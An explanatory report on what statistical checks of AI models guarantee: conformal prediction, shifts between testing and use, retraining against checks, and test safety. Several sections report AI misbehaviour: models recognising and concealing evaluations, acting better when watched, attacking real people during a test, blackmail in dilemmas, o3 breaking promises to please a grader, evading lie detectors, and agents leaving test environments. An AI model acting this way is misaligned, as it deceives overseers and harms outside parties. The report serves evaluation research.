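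Without such precautions, a threshold that looks good on the calibration data often performs worse in use. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared rules for setting thresholds in 190 evaluations with exchangeable data. A rule passed an evaluation if it missed its target in no more than 5% of random draws. The usual rule, which uses the calibration result without adjustment, failed 147 evaluations, with average violation rates of 29% to 48%. A rule with a safety margin based on the beta distribution reduced these rates to between 1.5% and 2.7%, but gave up between 51 and 165 decisions in every 1,000. The paper still recommends Learn Then Test to anyone who needs a guarantee.

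### Free-text answers

A language model can word a correct answer in too many ways to list. Doula and Mühlhäuser used only tasks with fixed labels, partly to make different settings easier to compare. For free text, they mention one conformal method that produces a set of candidate answers and another that filters the claims within a single answer.

The same rank argument applies to filtering false claims out of answers. Suppose reviewers mark every false claim in 99 answers, and the system assigns each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. An answer's score is the highest confidence of any false claim in it, or 0 if it has none. The developer uses the 90th smallest score as the threshold and deletes all claims with confidence at or below it from new answers. A new answer keeps a false claim only if its score is above the threshold, so at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claims.

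If the threshold is 0.8 and six of an answer's ten claims have a confidence above 0.8, the user sees only those six. If the model is often confidently wrong, the threshold will be close to 1 and little text will remain. An empty answer contains no false claims, so the guarantee would hold even if the system deleted everything. The developer therefore has to report how much text survives, just as the developer of a road-sign system has to report the size of its sets. The guarantee also depends on the reviewers, because the threshold may be too low if they overlook a false claim with high confidence during calibration.

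### Statistical answers from network verifiers

Some network verifiers now use conformal methods when a proof would take too long. For the 2026 competition, the developers of two Vanderbilt University tools, NNV and its Python successor n2v, described such modes. According to the NNV team's description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, NNV's conformal mode handles large networks and inputs better but provides only probabilistic guarantees. The competition accepts a reported proof unless another tool refutes it, so some of the "proofs" credited to these tools may be statistical guarantees.

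*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. The aim is to find which labels stay the same when someone alters the image within set limits. In simplified form, the method draws 4,000 altered images at random, runs the network on them and encloses the outputs in a convex region. It then draws 8,000 more, measures how far each output lies outside the region and enlarges the region by roughly the second-largest of these distances. With 99.7% confidence, the enlarged region contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of altered images drawn in the same way. A pixel counts as robust if its label is the same throughout the region.

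One calibration covers all the pixels together. A method that certified each of the 691,200 pixels in one of Hashemi and colleagues' street scenes separately, then added up the error probabilities, would have to keep each pixel's error probability below about 1.4 in a billion. Their analyses of networks with 5 to 15 million weights took 6 to 18 minutes on average. They also analysed a network with 66 million weights, at 99% coverage. The running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process an image, so these methods avoid the rapid growth in the number of cases that slows branch-and-bound.

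Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV's statistical mode on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in photographs. They checked three randomly chosen claims about changes of up to 1/255 in pixel values. For each claim, they used 9,230 calibration samples to get 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence, and after about two minutes the tool reported that the claim held.

For a single claim, a simpler test would establish as much as the conformal method. If 6,905 random samples contain no violation, the zero-failure formula gives 99.9% confidence that at most 0.1% of such samples violate the claim. But the conformal method describes the possible outputs, and one can use that description to check other claims about the same inputs.

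Exchangeability is easy to ensure here because a computer draws both the calibration samples and the new ones from the same distribution. But the tester chooses that distribution, and an attacker does not pick alterations at random. An ordinary robustness proof rules out every harmful alteration within the limits, whereas the statistical result allows up to one in a thousand alterations drawn from that distribution to be harmful, so an attacker could still find one.

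## What happens to a statistical guarantee when use differs from testing?

Held-out tests and conformal prediction assume very little about the model, but they require the cases in use to come from the same source as the test cases. The conformal proof uses this assumption once, to show that the score of a new photograph's correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. This is true only if the new photograph could have swapped places with any of the calibration photographs. Suppose the developer calibrated the road-sign network in daylight and the car then drives at night. If the network gives correct labels a low probability in the dark, most of the new scores land near rank 100, above the threshold. The sets then miss the correct label far more than 10% of the time, or every time if all the night-time scores are above the threshold.

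If a model passes 3,000 held-out test cases without a failure, its failure rate on cases of that kind is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. This remains true however the model is used later. But the developer wants to know the failure rate in use, and the bound applies to that rate only if the cases in use have the same distribution as the test cases. If they don't, running more tests of the same kind only makes the estimate of the failure rate in testing more precise.

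### How much a given difference can cost

If the developer can limit how much use differs from testing, part of the guarantee survives. The usual measure is the total variation distance. Let P(A) be the probability that a test case belongs to some set of cases A, and Q(A) the same probability in use. The distance d is the largest gap that any set produces:

d = max |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no cases in common.

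Once the developer has calibrated the system, the threshold no longer changes. The cases for which the prediction set contains the right answer then form one definite set, so their probability in use is at most d lower than in testing. Averaging over calibration sets gives

coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − d.

At a distance of 0.2, a 90% guarantee drops to 70%. By the same argument, a failure rate can rise by at most the distance d. This bound is weak when failures must be rare, because even a distance of 0.01 can raise a certified rate from 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times as high.

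The bound is often too pessimistic, because coverage depends on the cases only through their scores. Questions about law and questions about medicine may have no prompts in common, so the distance between them is 1 and the bound is useless. But if the correct answers' scores have the same distribution in both subjects, coverage doesn't change. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that uses this fact. Calculating those scores for real use requires the correct answers, which developers usually don't have.

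### A changed mix of requests

Suppose a language model fails on 1% of common requests and 20% of rare ones. If 5% of requests are rare, its overall failure rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

If the product then becomes popular with people who make the rare requests, and these grow to half the total, the rate becomes

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

The model handles each kind of request exactly as well as before, but its overall failure rate is now 10%, even though the developer had correctly certified a rate below 2%.

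The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.45, so the bound above allows a failure rate of up to 46.95%. The actual increase is much smaller because the rare requests are only 19 percentage points more likely to fail than the common ones they displaced. A different bound works better for rare failures. If no kind of case is more than B times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most B times the rate in testing. Here B is 10, so a certified rate of 0.1% could rise to at most 1%.

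Lin and colleagues measured how much a change of subject affects conformal prediction. They took multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects from the MMLU benchmark and tested 16 open language models on all 272 ordered pairs of subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. Every model had pairs for which coverage fell well below the 90% target, and several models fell short on more than half the pairs. If easy cases become more common, coverage instead rises above the target and the sets are larger than they need to be.

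### Users and conversations that react to the model

A test on randomly chosen requests estimates how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. Someone who wants help with a crime may reword a request until the model complies, then share the wording with others. That wording may have had almost no chance of appearing in the test, so there is no useful value of B. According to a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Hours of expert effort measure resistance to attack better than a failure rate does, though they depend on the experts' skill.

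In long interactions, the model's own output becomes part of its later input. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps when its previous step was right, but in 90% of steps that follow a mistake, because it builds on what it got wrong. A test of separate steps, each with a correct history, gives a failure rate of 1%. Over a long task, the share of wrong steps settles at the value e for which

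e = 0.01(1 − e) + 0.9e,

which is about 9.1%. Testers can avoid this error by treating each whole task as one case and letting the model produce its own history. They then have far fewer cases. If 3,000 steps make up 30 tasks, a clean record limits the failure rate to about 10% of tasks.

### Changed run settings

Even identical questions can produce different scores if the developer runs the model under different settings. Doula and Mühlhäuser studied two settings that often change after calibration, quantisation and temperature. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory. Temperature is a number T by which the system divides the model's raw scores before converting them into probabilities, so a lower T gives the highest-scoring answer more of the probability.

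For example, suppose a model gives three possible answers raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the second answer is correct. The correct answer gets a probability of 31% at temperature T = 2, but only 12% at T = 0.5. If calibration at T = 2 set the minimum probability for including an answer at 25%, the prediction set contains the correct answer at T = 2 but not at T = 0.5. The weights, the question and the order of the three answers are the same in both cases.

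Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight language models with up to about 7 billion weights. They combined three levels of quantisation (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2, for twelve settings in total. The target coverage was 90%. The table shows results for three of the four benchmarks with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, averaged over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
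|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

For the last column, Doula and Mühlhäuser took the lowest coverage each model had with any of the other eleven calibration settings. With the worst calibration settings, nearly half the sets on MMLU-Pro omitted the right answer, although the questions and the trained model were the same. The fourth benchmark, MobileActions, which is about operating a phone, was the least affected, but six of the eight models still fell below the target in the worst case.

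The averages hide large differences between models. On DBpedia-14, average coverage with mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another. With 4-bit weights, worst-case coverage on the same benchmark, averaged over all four temperatures, ranged from 22% to 89%. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicts which changes do harm.

Low temperature in use was consistently the most sensitive condition. At T = 0.5, the MMLU-Pro results hardly changed when Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over the three levels of quantisation in use instead of using 4 bits alone. They conclude that a change in either temperature or quantisation is enough to cause a problem. But the averages don't cleanly separate the two effects, because the calibration settings still differed in both temperature and quantisation. The experiments also don't show how large the effect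 is for frontier models or free-text answers. A conformal certificate for a language model should still list the settings it covers.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can itself create a difference between testing and use if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose it fails in 0.1% of cases when it thinks it is in a test and in 5% of cases otherwise. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured failure rate is

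0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

If the model never classifies a real request as a test, its rate in real use is 5%. The rate in testing can differ even if the test questions match real requests in every respect that matters to users, as long as something about the questions lets the model identify them as tests.

Models now recognise many tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time. According to cheema, Anthropic found that two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were the most aware of their situation among its recent models.

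The 80% alone does not show how well the model can tell tests from real use, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test during real use. If it suspected a test in 5% of real tasks, its suspicions would distinguish the two well, and the total variation distance between test and use would be at least 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. If the rate were 75%, its suspicions would reveal very little.

False alarms happen and can be dangerous. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.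 The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. According to IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness of AISI's tests in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor had identified fewer evaluations (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often, in 11% of interactions. A tester who only searched the transcripts for remarks about testing would have missed most of the cases where the model recognized a test.

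A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for a failure rate only if it changes what the model does. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of whether such choices made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

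A more direct method is to tell the model that it is being tested and compare the results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task designed to tempt the model to cheat, adding one line at the start to say that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%. The result is also relevant to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. It comes from a couple of days' work on one task, chosen because it had been especially revealing before, and peralice calls it very tentative. On another task, which had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway.

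Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, similarly reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced such behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) describes the worst case, a model capable of deception that appears harmless in evaluations and behaves differently after release. These experiments show that good behaviour in a recognised test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because the test itself may have caused the good behaviour, but they don't show that any released model plans to deceive in this way. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that recognition may be more widespread than the company believes.

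### What each remedy assumes

When the mix of cases changes in a known way, the tester can reweight the old results. The weight of a case x is the likelihood ratio

r(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in testing.

In the earlier example, rare requests go from 5% to 50% of the total, so each gets a weight of 10, and each common request gets 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Suppose the tester had 2,000 cases, with 20 failures among 100 rare requests and 19 among 1,900 common ones. The reweighted failure rate is

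(20 × 10 + 19 × 0.53) / 2,000 = 10.5%,

which is the correct rate for the new mix. The estimate is less precise than the number of cases suggests, because it relies heavily on the 100 rare requests. By a standard formula for the effective sample size, which Lin and colleagues also use, the 2,000 weighted cases are worth about 380 unweighted ones.

Tibshirani and others applied such weights to conformal prediction in 2019. Their method weights each calibration score in proportion to r(x), rather than equally, when it sets the threshold. This restores the full guarantee if the ratios are correct and each input has the same distribution of right answers in use as in testing. A developer can estimate the ratios by training a classifier to distinguish test inputs from real ones, without needing the right answers for the real inputs. But weights cannot correct for cases that never occurred in the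 test, such as a new jailbreak. If a model recognises every test, the results contain no information about how it behaves when it does not detect one.

Estimating the ratios is also impractical for raw text, because there are too many possible prompts. Lin and colleagues therefore convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and estimate the ratios from those. A prompt very unlike the calibration data could still get such a large weight that its prediction set would have to contain every answer. To prevent this, they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. In their experiments, the method raised median coverage for all 16 models, especially where ordinary conformal prediction had done worst, and made the sets only modestly larger. Coverage remained below 90% for some pairs of subjects. The method needs a batch of prompts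 from real use, and its coverage is close to the target only if prompts with similar meanings have similar scores.

Subgroup methods assume that use is a new mixture of groups the developer already has data on. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate each group's share λₖ of the cases in use. If group k has nₖ calibration scores, of which mₖ(q) are at most q, they choose the smallest threshold q for which

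Σ λₖ mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

If two equally common groups have 99 calibration cases each, a threshold that admits 98 scores from the easy group and 82 from the hard one is enough for a 90% guarantee, since 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.9. If all the cases in use came from the hard group, the threshold would have to admit 90 of that group's scores. The classifier used to estimate the groups' shares may be wrong about individual cases, but its estimates of those shares have to be right on average.

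Wang and colleagues tried this on photographs in 26 groups, with 100 random mixtures and a target of 95%. Their methods met the target for every mixture, while ordinary conformal prediction missed it for some. They also made a version for developers who don't know the groups. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. This version met the target for most mixtures, but it has no proven guarantee. In a test with the language model Llama-3-8B, it kept the share of false answers it detected closer to the target as the mixture of trivia and mathematics questions changed.

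A developer who can't estimate the mixture can calibrate each group or setting separately and use the highest, or worst-case, threshold. The prediction sets are then at least as large as the right threshold would make them, so the guarantee holds for every listed group and every mixture of them. The guarantee now depends on the list being complete. In the experiments of Doula and Mühlhäuser, this method restored 90% coverage for nearly all models and benchmarks but produced larger sets. Pooling the calibration data from all twelve settings gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro, because pooling protects only the average over a fixed mixture of settings. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the worst-case threshold always met the target but far exceeded it.

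The developer can also keep recalibrating on real use. A method that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 adjusts the system's working error level after each case. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, every miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next prediction sets larger, and every hit raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one case in ten is a miss. Over 10,000 cases, the share of misses is certain to be within one percentage point of 10%, whatever the cases are and however the model behaves, so the guarantee holds even against attackers and with models that recognise tests. But someone has to find out the right answer after each prediction. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so many misses may occur together just after a change, and the correction comes too late if a single miss can do irreversible harm.

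## What is a pass worth if models are selected or retrained to pass?

Compiler developers trace a failed validation to a bug and fix it. When a neural network fails a check, its developers often train another or retrain the one that failed, then check again. Selecting or retraining models this way can change how much a pass is worth, even if the test cases match real use perfectly.

### The share of passing models that are bad

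Call a model bad if it lacks the required property. Let b be the share of bad models among those a procedure produces, m the probability that a bad model passes the check, and g the probability that a good one passes. By Bayes' rule,

P(bad | pass) = bm / (bm + (1 − b)g).

Suppose 20% of models are bad, and the check passes 10% of bad models and rejects 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are bad, and 20 of these pass. Of the 800 good models, 760 pass. So 20 of the 780 passing models, or 2.6%, are bad.

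If a model fails, the developer can train a new one, changing only the seed, and repeat this until a model passes. Each attempt draws from the same distribution of models, so as long as the check's errors are independent from one model to the next, the probability that the passing model is bad is still 2.6%, however many attempts it took.

Retraining the failed model is different, because the developer now changes the model in response to the check. The change may remove the flaw, or it may turn it into one that the check misses. If retraining favours such flaws, so that half of all bad models pass, the share becomes

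(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 11.6%.

The procedure produces as many bad models as before, but it seems to have improved because the overall pass rate rises from 78% to 86%.

The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the distinction with a search for a French speaker. Someone who asks strangers to translate a phrase, and picks the first who can, will probably find a French speaker. Bob instead puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who asks him for it in French. The first passer-by looks up the translation and takes the money, so Bob learns nothing about who speaks French.

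The post also considers the objection that good models may be rare and the check weak. If only 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the probability of alignment from 1% to only about 2%. Selecting models without retraining them doesn't make a pass weaker evidence, but it doesn't make it stronger either.

For most alignment tests, nobody knows m. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test detects 60% of faults than if it detects 99%. In the example above, 9.5% of passing models would be bad at the first detection rate and 0.3% at the second. The post proposes measuring the detection rate by planting known faults in models, as auditing experiments do. But a rate measured before retraining may not apply afterwards, because the faults that survive retraining may be the hardest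 to detect.

### Reusing a test set

A statistical test at 95% confidence limits m to 5% and assumes nothing about b, but the limit is for one model. If a developer puts twenty unfit candidates through independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

As with several candidate thresholds, the simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of candidates, which gives each of the twenty a limit of 0.25%. Certifying a failure rate of at most 0.1% then takes 5,989 clean cases instead of 2,995. The correction also works if all the candidates share one test set, provided the developer fixed the list of candidates before seeing any results.

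A held-out test set can overstate a model's accuracy if the developer uses earlier results to design the next candidate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random measurements each and gave every case a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new cases. They used half the cases for training and held out the other half for testing. They kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the same holdout was over 63%, because each measurement had been selected partly for its chance correlation with the label in the holdout, and these small correlations added up.

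Their remedy, a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the test cases. When the developer asks for a model's average error, the program compares the training and holdout averages. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The program also adds noise to the threshold so the developer cannot work out the holdout figure from repeated questions.

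The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that use up the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. In a repeat of the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. When 20 of the measurements were informative, the developer could still find a good classifier. These experiments show that the idea works in practice, but they used less noise than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them. The method also needs many cases to measure rare failures. The number of cases grows with 1/τ², where τ is the permitted error in the estimate, so an estimate accurate to 0.1 percentage points takes well over a million.

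Releasing only a pass-or-fail verdict also protects the test set. Suppose a developer learns nothing except "fail" after each attempt and stops at the first pass. The only history that leads to a tenth attempt is nine failures, so the developer's plan determines the tenth model in advance, and dividing the 5% by the number of attempts is still valid. A developer who sees which cases failed could train on those cases and get a perfect score without improving on any others.

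Dwork and colleagues extend this argument to longer exchanges with a second method, SparseValidate. A hundred yes-or-no answers have 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, but only 5,051 if at most two of the answers can be "yes". The permitted error must be divided among the possible histories, so limiting the number of "yes" answers leaves a larger share for each history. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also proposes releasing only yes-or-no answers, which lets its method handle a wider range of claims than Thresholdout.

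All these methods protect against luck in the choice of test cases, but not against a kind of failure that the test leaves out.

### Training toward a sound check

A sound check never passes a bad model, so m is 0 and, by Bayes' rule, the probability that a passing model is bad is also 0, whatever b is. The developer can therefore train the model to pass the check without weakening it, at least for the property it covers. Certified training does this for robustness to small changes in an image.

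The starting point is adversarial training, which looks for weights that minimise the average over the training examples of

max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ of size at most ε.

Finding this maximum exactly takes too long for a large network. An attack, which searches for a harmful change, may underestimate the maximum by missing the worst change, while interval bounds overestimate it. Certified training includes the overestimate in the loss, which pushes the network toward weights that make the bounds tight. A verifier then has a better chance of proving that the finished network is robust.

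For the 2026 verification competition, Konstantin Kaulen supplied six image classifiers trained in this way. Ladner and colleagues report results from running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proved that no permitted change alters the answer.

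| Images and largest change per colour value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
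| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In the first row, about 11% of the images were classified correctly but neither certified nor timed out, which means the verifier found a harmful change for each of them. The wide network in the second row has a lower certified accuracy, but it isn't necessarily less robust. Its certified images and timeouts add up to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network, so branch-and-bound may have run out of time on images that are safe.

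Training a network to be robust lowers its ordinary accuracy. Networks trained without regard to robustness classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while those trained to withstand changes of 8/255 classify about 57% correctly. Some of this loss may be unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a theorem that, for some kinds of data, every robust classifier must give up useful information. Suppose each of 10,000 measurements averages +0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement is nearly useless, but the mean of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it identifies the class almost every time. An attacker who can shift every measurement by 0.1 can reverse the result. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore these measurements, even though they are excellent evidence when nobody tampers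 with them.

Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness, because certified training has settings that favour one or the other. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), researchers had not systematically explored the best available combinations of the two.

Testing with attacks avoids the verifier's timeouts but is not sound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and the share of images that a standard set of attacks failed to break. The true share of robust images lies between these two figures, with certified accuracy as the lower bound. A network trained against one attack may still fail against a stronger one, whereas a valid proof covers every attack within the stated limits, but none outside them. A verifier with a bug is not sound either, and a developer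 who tried enough networks against it could end up selecting one that triggers the bug.

### Training toward a leaky check

If a check can miss faults, training a model to pass it rewards hiding a fault from the check as much as removing it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) covers both outcomes, using a lie detector to score a language model's answers during training. The detector's scores depend mostly on whether an answer is true, but they also depend to some extent on irrelevant features, and an answer written by hand fooled it.

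A check can also lose its value without any evasion, if training fixes the model's behavior only in the situations the check covers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, and the rate fell to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

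Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. They got the same improvement on the test by training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma. This training also improved the results of a broader alignment assessment. The low score on the test was better evidence of alignment after this training because the training data looked so little like the test.

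The same thing happened with a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in other ways.

Training may also teach a model to look for whatever earns a good score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automatic process that scores answers) rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants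 honesty. In the other, the two preferences are swapped.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. The late version of o3 broke its promise in 87% of runs when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, while their preferences among those three changed much less.

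A model like the late version will tend to do well on any test if it correctly guesses what the test rewards, so a good score no longer distinguishes it from a model that would behave well anyway. Højmark and colleagues suspect that retraining such a model after it fails may only correct its beliefs about what is rewarded in that situation. More varied training cases may not help either, since a model that correctly predicts the grader gets full marks on those too.

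The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The method changes the model it measures, and the researchers had to refine the documents extensively before the method gave reliable results. A reader of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum post about the paper, asked whether the method works partly because nobody yet uses it in training. If so, it would lose its value once developers began training models to do well on it.

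### Tools that survive being trained on

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger calls an interpretability tool "robust-to-training" if it still gives correct answers after a developer has trained on its output. Suppose a tool reports that a model cares about gold coins, and the developer adds a penalty to the loss whenever the tool reports this. The model would stop caring about gold coins if the tool were robust, but otherwise it might go on caring in a form the tool can't detect.

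This is a weaker requirement than soundness, because the tool has to withstand only the changes that training actually makes. Even so, Hubinger described progress toward it as "essentially nonexistent" when he wrote the post. He thinks the best approach is to understand each change to the weights as training makes it, so that one can see whether the change made the model more transparent or exploited a weakness in the tool. A developer who wants to train against an interpretability tool would therefore need to understand the training process as well as the finished model.

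Less robust tools can still be useful for research. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* describes using a detector to study ways of removing misalignment, by repeatedly testing or even training against the detector. This research is more useful when the detector is more robust.

### Keeping a check informative

The usual advice is to keep some checks out of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are more useful when held back, and that how well a developer can measure the result depends on the ones held back. A developer who holds back a good measure therefore gives up the improvement that training on it could have made to the model.

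In the earlier example, retraining raised the share of bad models among those that pass to 11.6%. Suppose the developer also has a reserved check that passes 10% of bad models and 95% of good ones. If its errors are independent of the first check's, only 1.4% of the models that pass both are bad. If it misses the same flaws as the first check, the share is about 12%, because the second check rejects some good models and no bad ones. One could measure this overlap by training models with planted faults against one detection method and seeing how much worse the others become.

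A reserved check also becomes less reliable once a developer retrains in response to a failure, because the result has then influenced the next model, even if the test cases never entered the training data. A model may still recognise a secret test as a test. Anthropic also advises caution about its own audits because the scenarios often contain details tailored to the models it was testing at the time. A newer model may fail less often partly because nobody has yet found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

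Independent testers can keep the test cases secret, draw new ones for each model and release only a verdict. This prevents a developer from training on the test, deliberately or by accident. These measures don't help with blind spots if the testers use the same methods as the developer.

Finding the cause of a failure before retraining, as compiler developers do, addresses the problem more directly. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the model might have generalised badly from other training, or the safety training might have left a gap. Their experiments mainly supported the last explanation, because nearly all the safety training was ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with tools. They now propose a cause, test it (for example by training with and without a suspect part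 of the data), and judge possible fixes on a test unlike anything in training. They say they don't fully understand why some of their fixes work.

Developers can also record how many models they tried. The 2.6% in the first example assumes that 20% of models are bad. Nobody knows the true share in practice, but a long run of failures suggests that it is higher. A second procedure might use the same check but produce bad models 99% of the time. A pass on the first attempt is about seven times as likely under the first procedure, but nine failures followed by a pass are about 40,000 times as likely under the second, where 91% of passing models are bad.

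The certificate for the final model would look the same in both cases. To interpret it, an outsider needs to know how many models came before, which checks influenced the training, and what the developer changed after each failure. The outsider cannot learn these things by examining the model alone, because they are facts about the process that produced it.

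## When must a model be checked, and how long does the result hold?

A validator can check a compiled program before anyone runs it, but many checks on a trained model involve running it. If the model can act, it may do harm before the check is complete. A passing result also applies only to the version that was checked, and developers keep changing their models.

### Reading a model and running it

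Some checks read the weights without running the model. Bound propagation, for example, calculates what a network could output for a whole region of inputs. Held-out tests and conformal prediction run the model on every test case. Interpretability audits usually run it too, because they examine activations, which exist only while the model is processing an input.

For large language models, checks that only read the weights can't yet establish much, so developers depend on checks that run the model. Running a model is fairly safe as long as the software only records the output. The danger grows when another program executes the output as commands, as happens with agents. Testers can't take an agent's tools away, because they need to know what the model does with them. They can simulate the tools, but a crude simulation is easy to recognise as a test.

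In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and reached the systems of outside organisations. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the European Commission was in talks with both companies by the end of July. Anthropic later resumed outside cybersecurity testing with additional safeguards, according to the trade publication PYMNTS.

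A made-up example shows how the risk depends on the way a test is run. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment in 1% of runs, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If the testers complete 3,000 runs before reading the records, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01)³⁰⁰⁰ = 26%.

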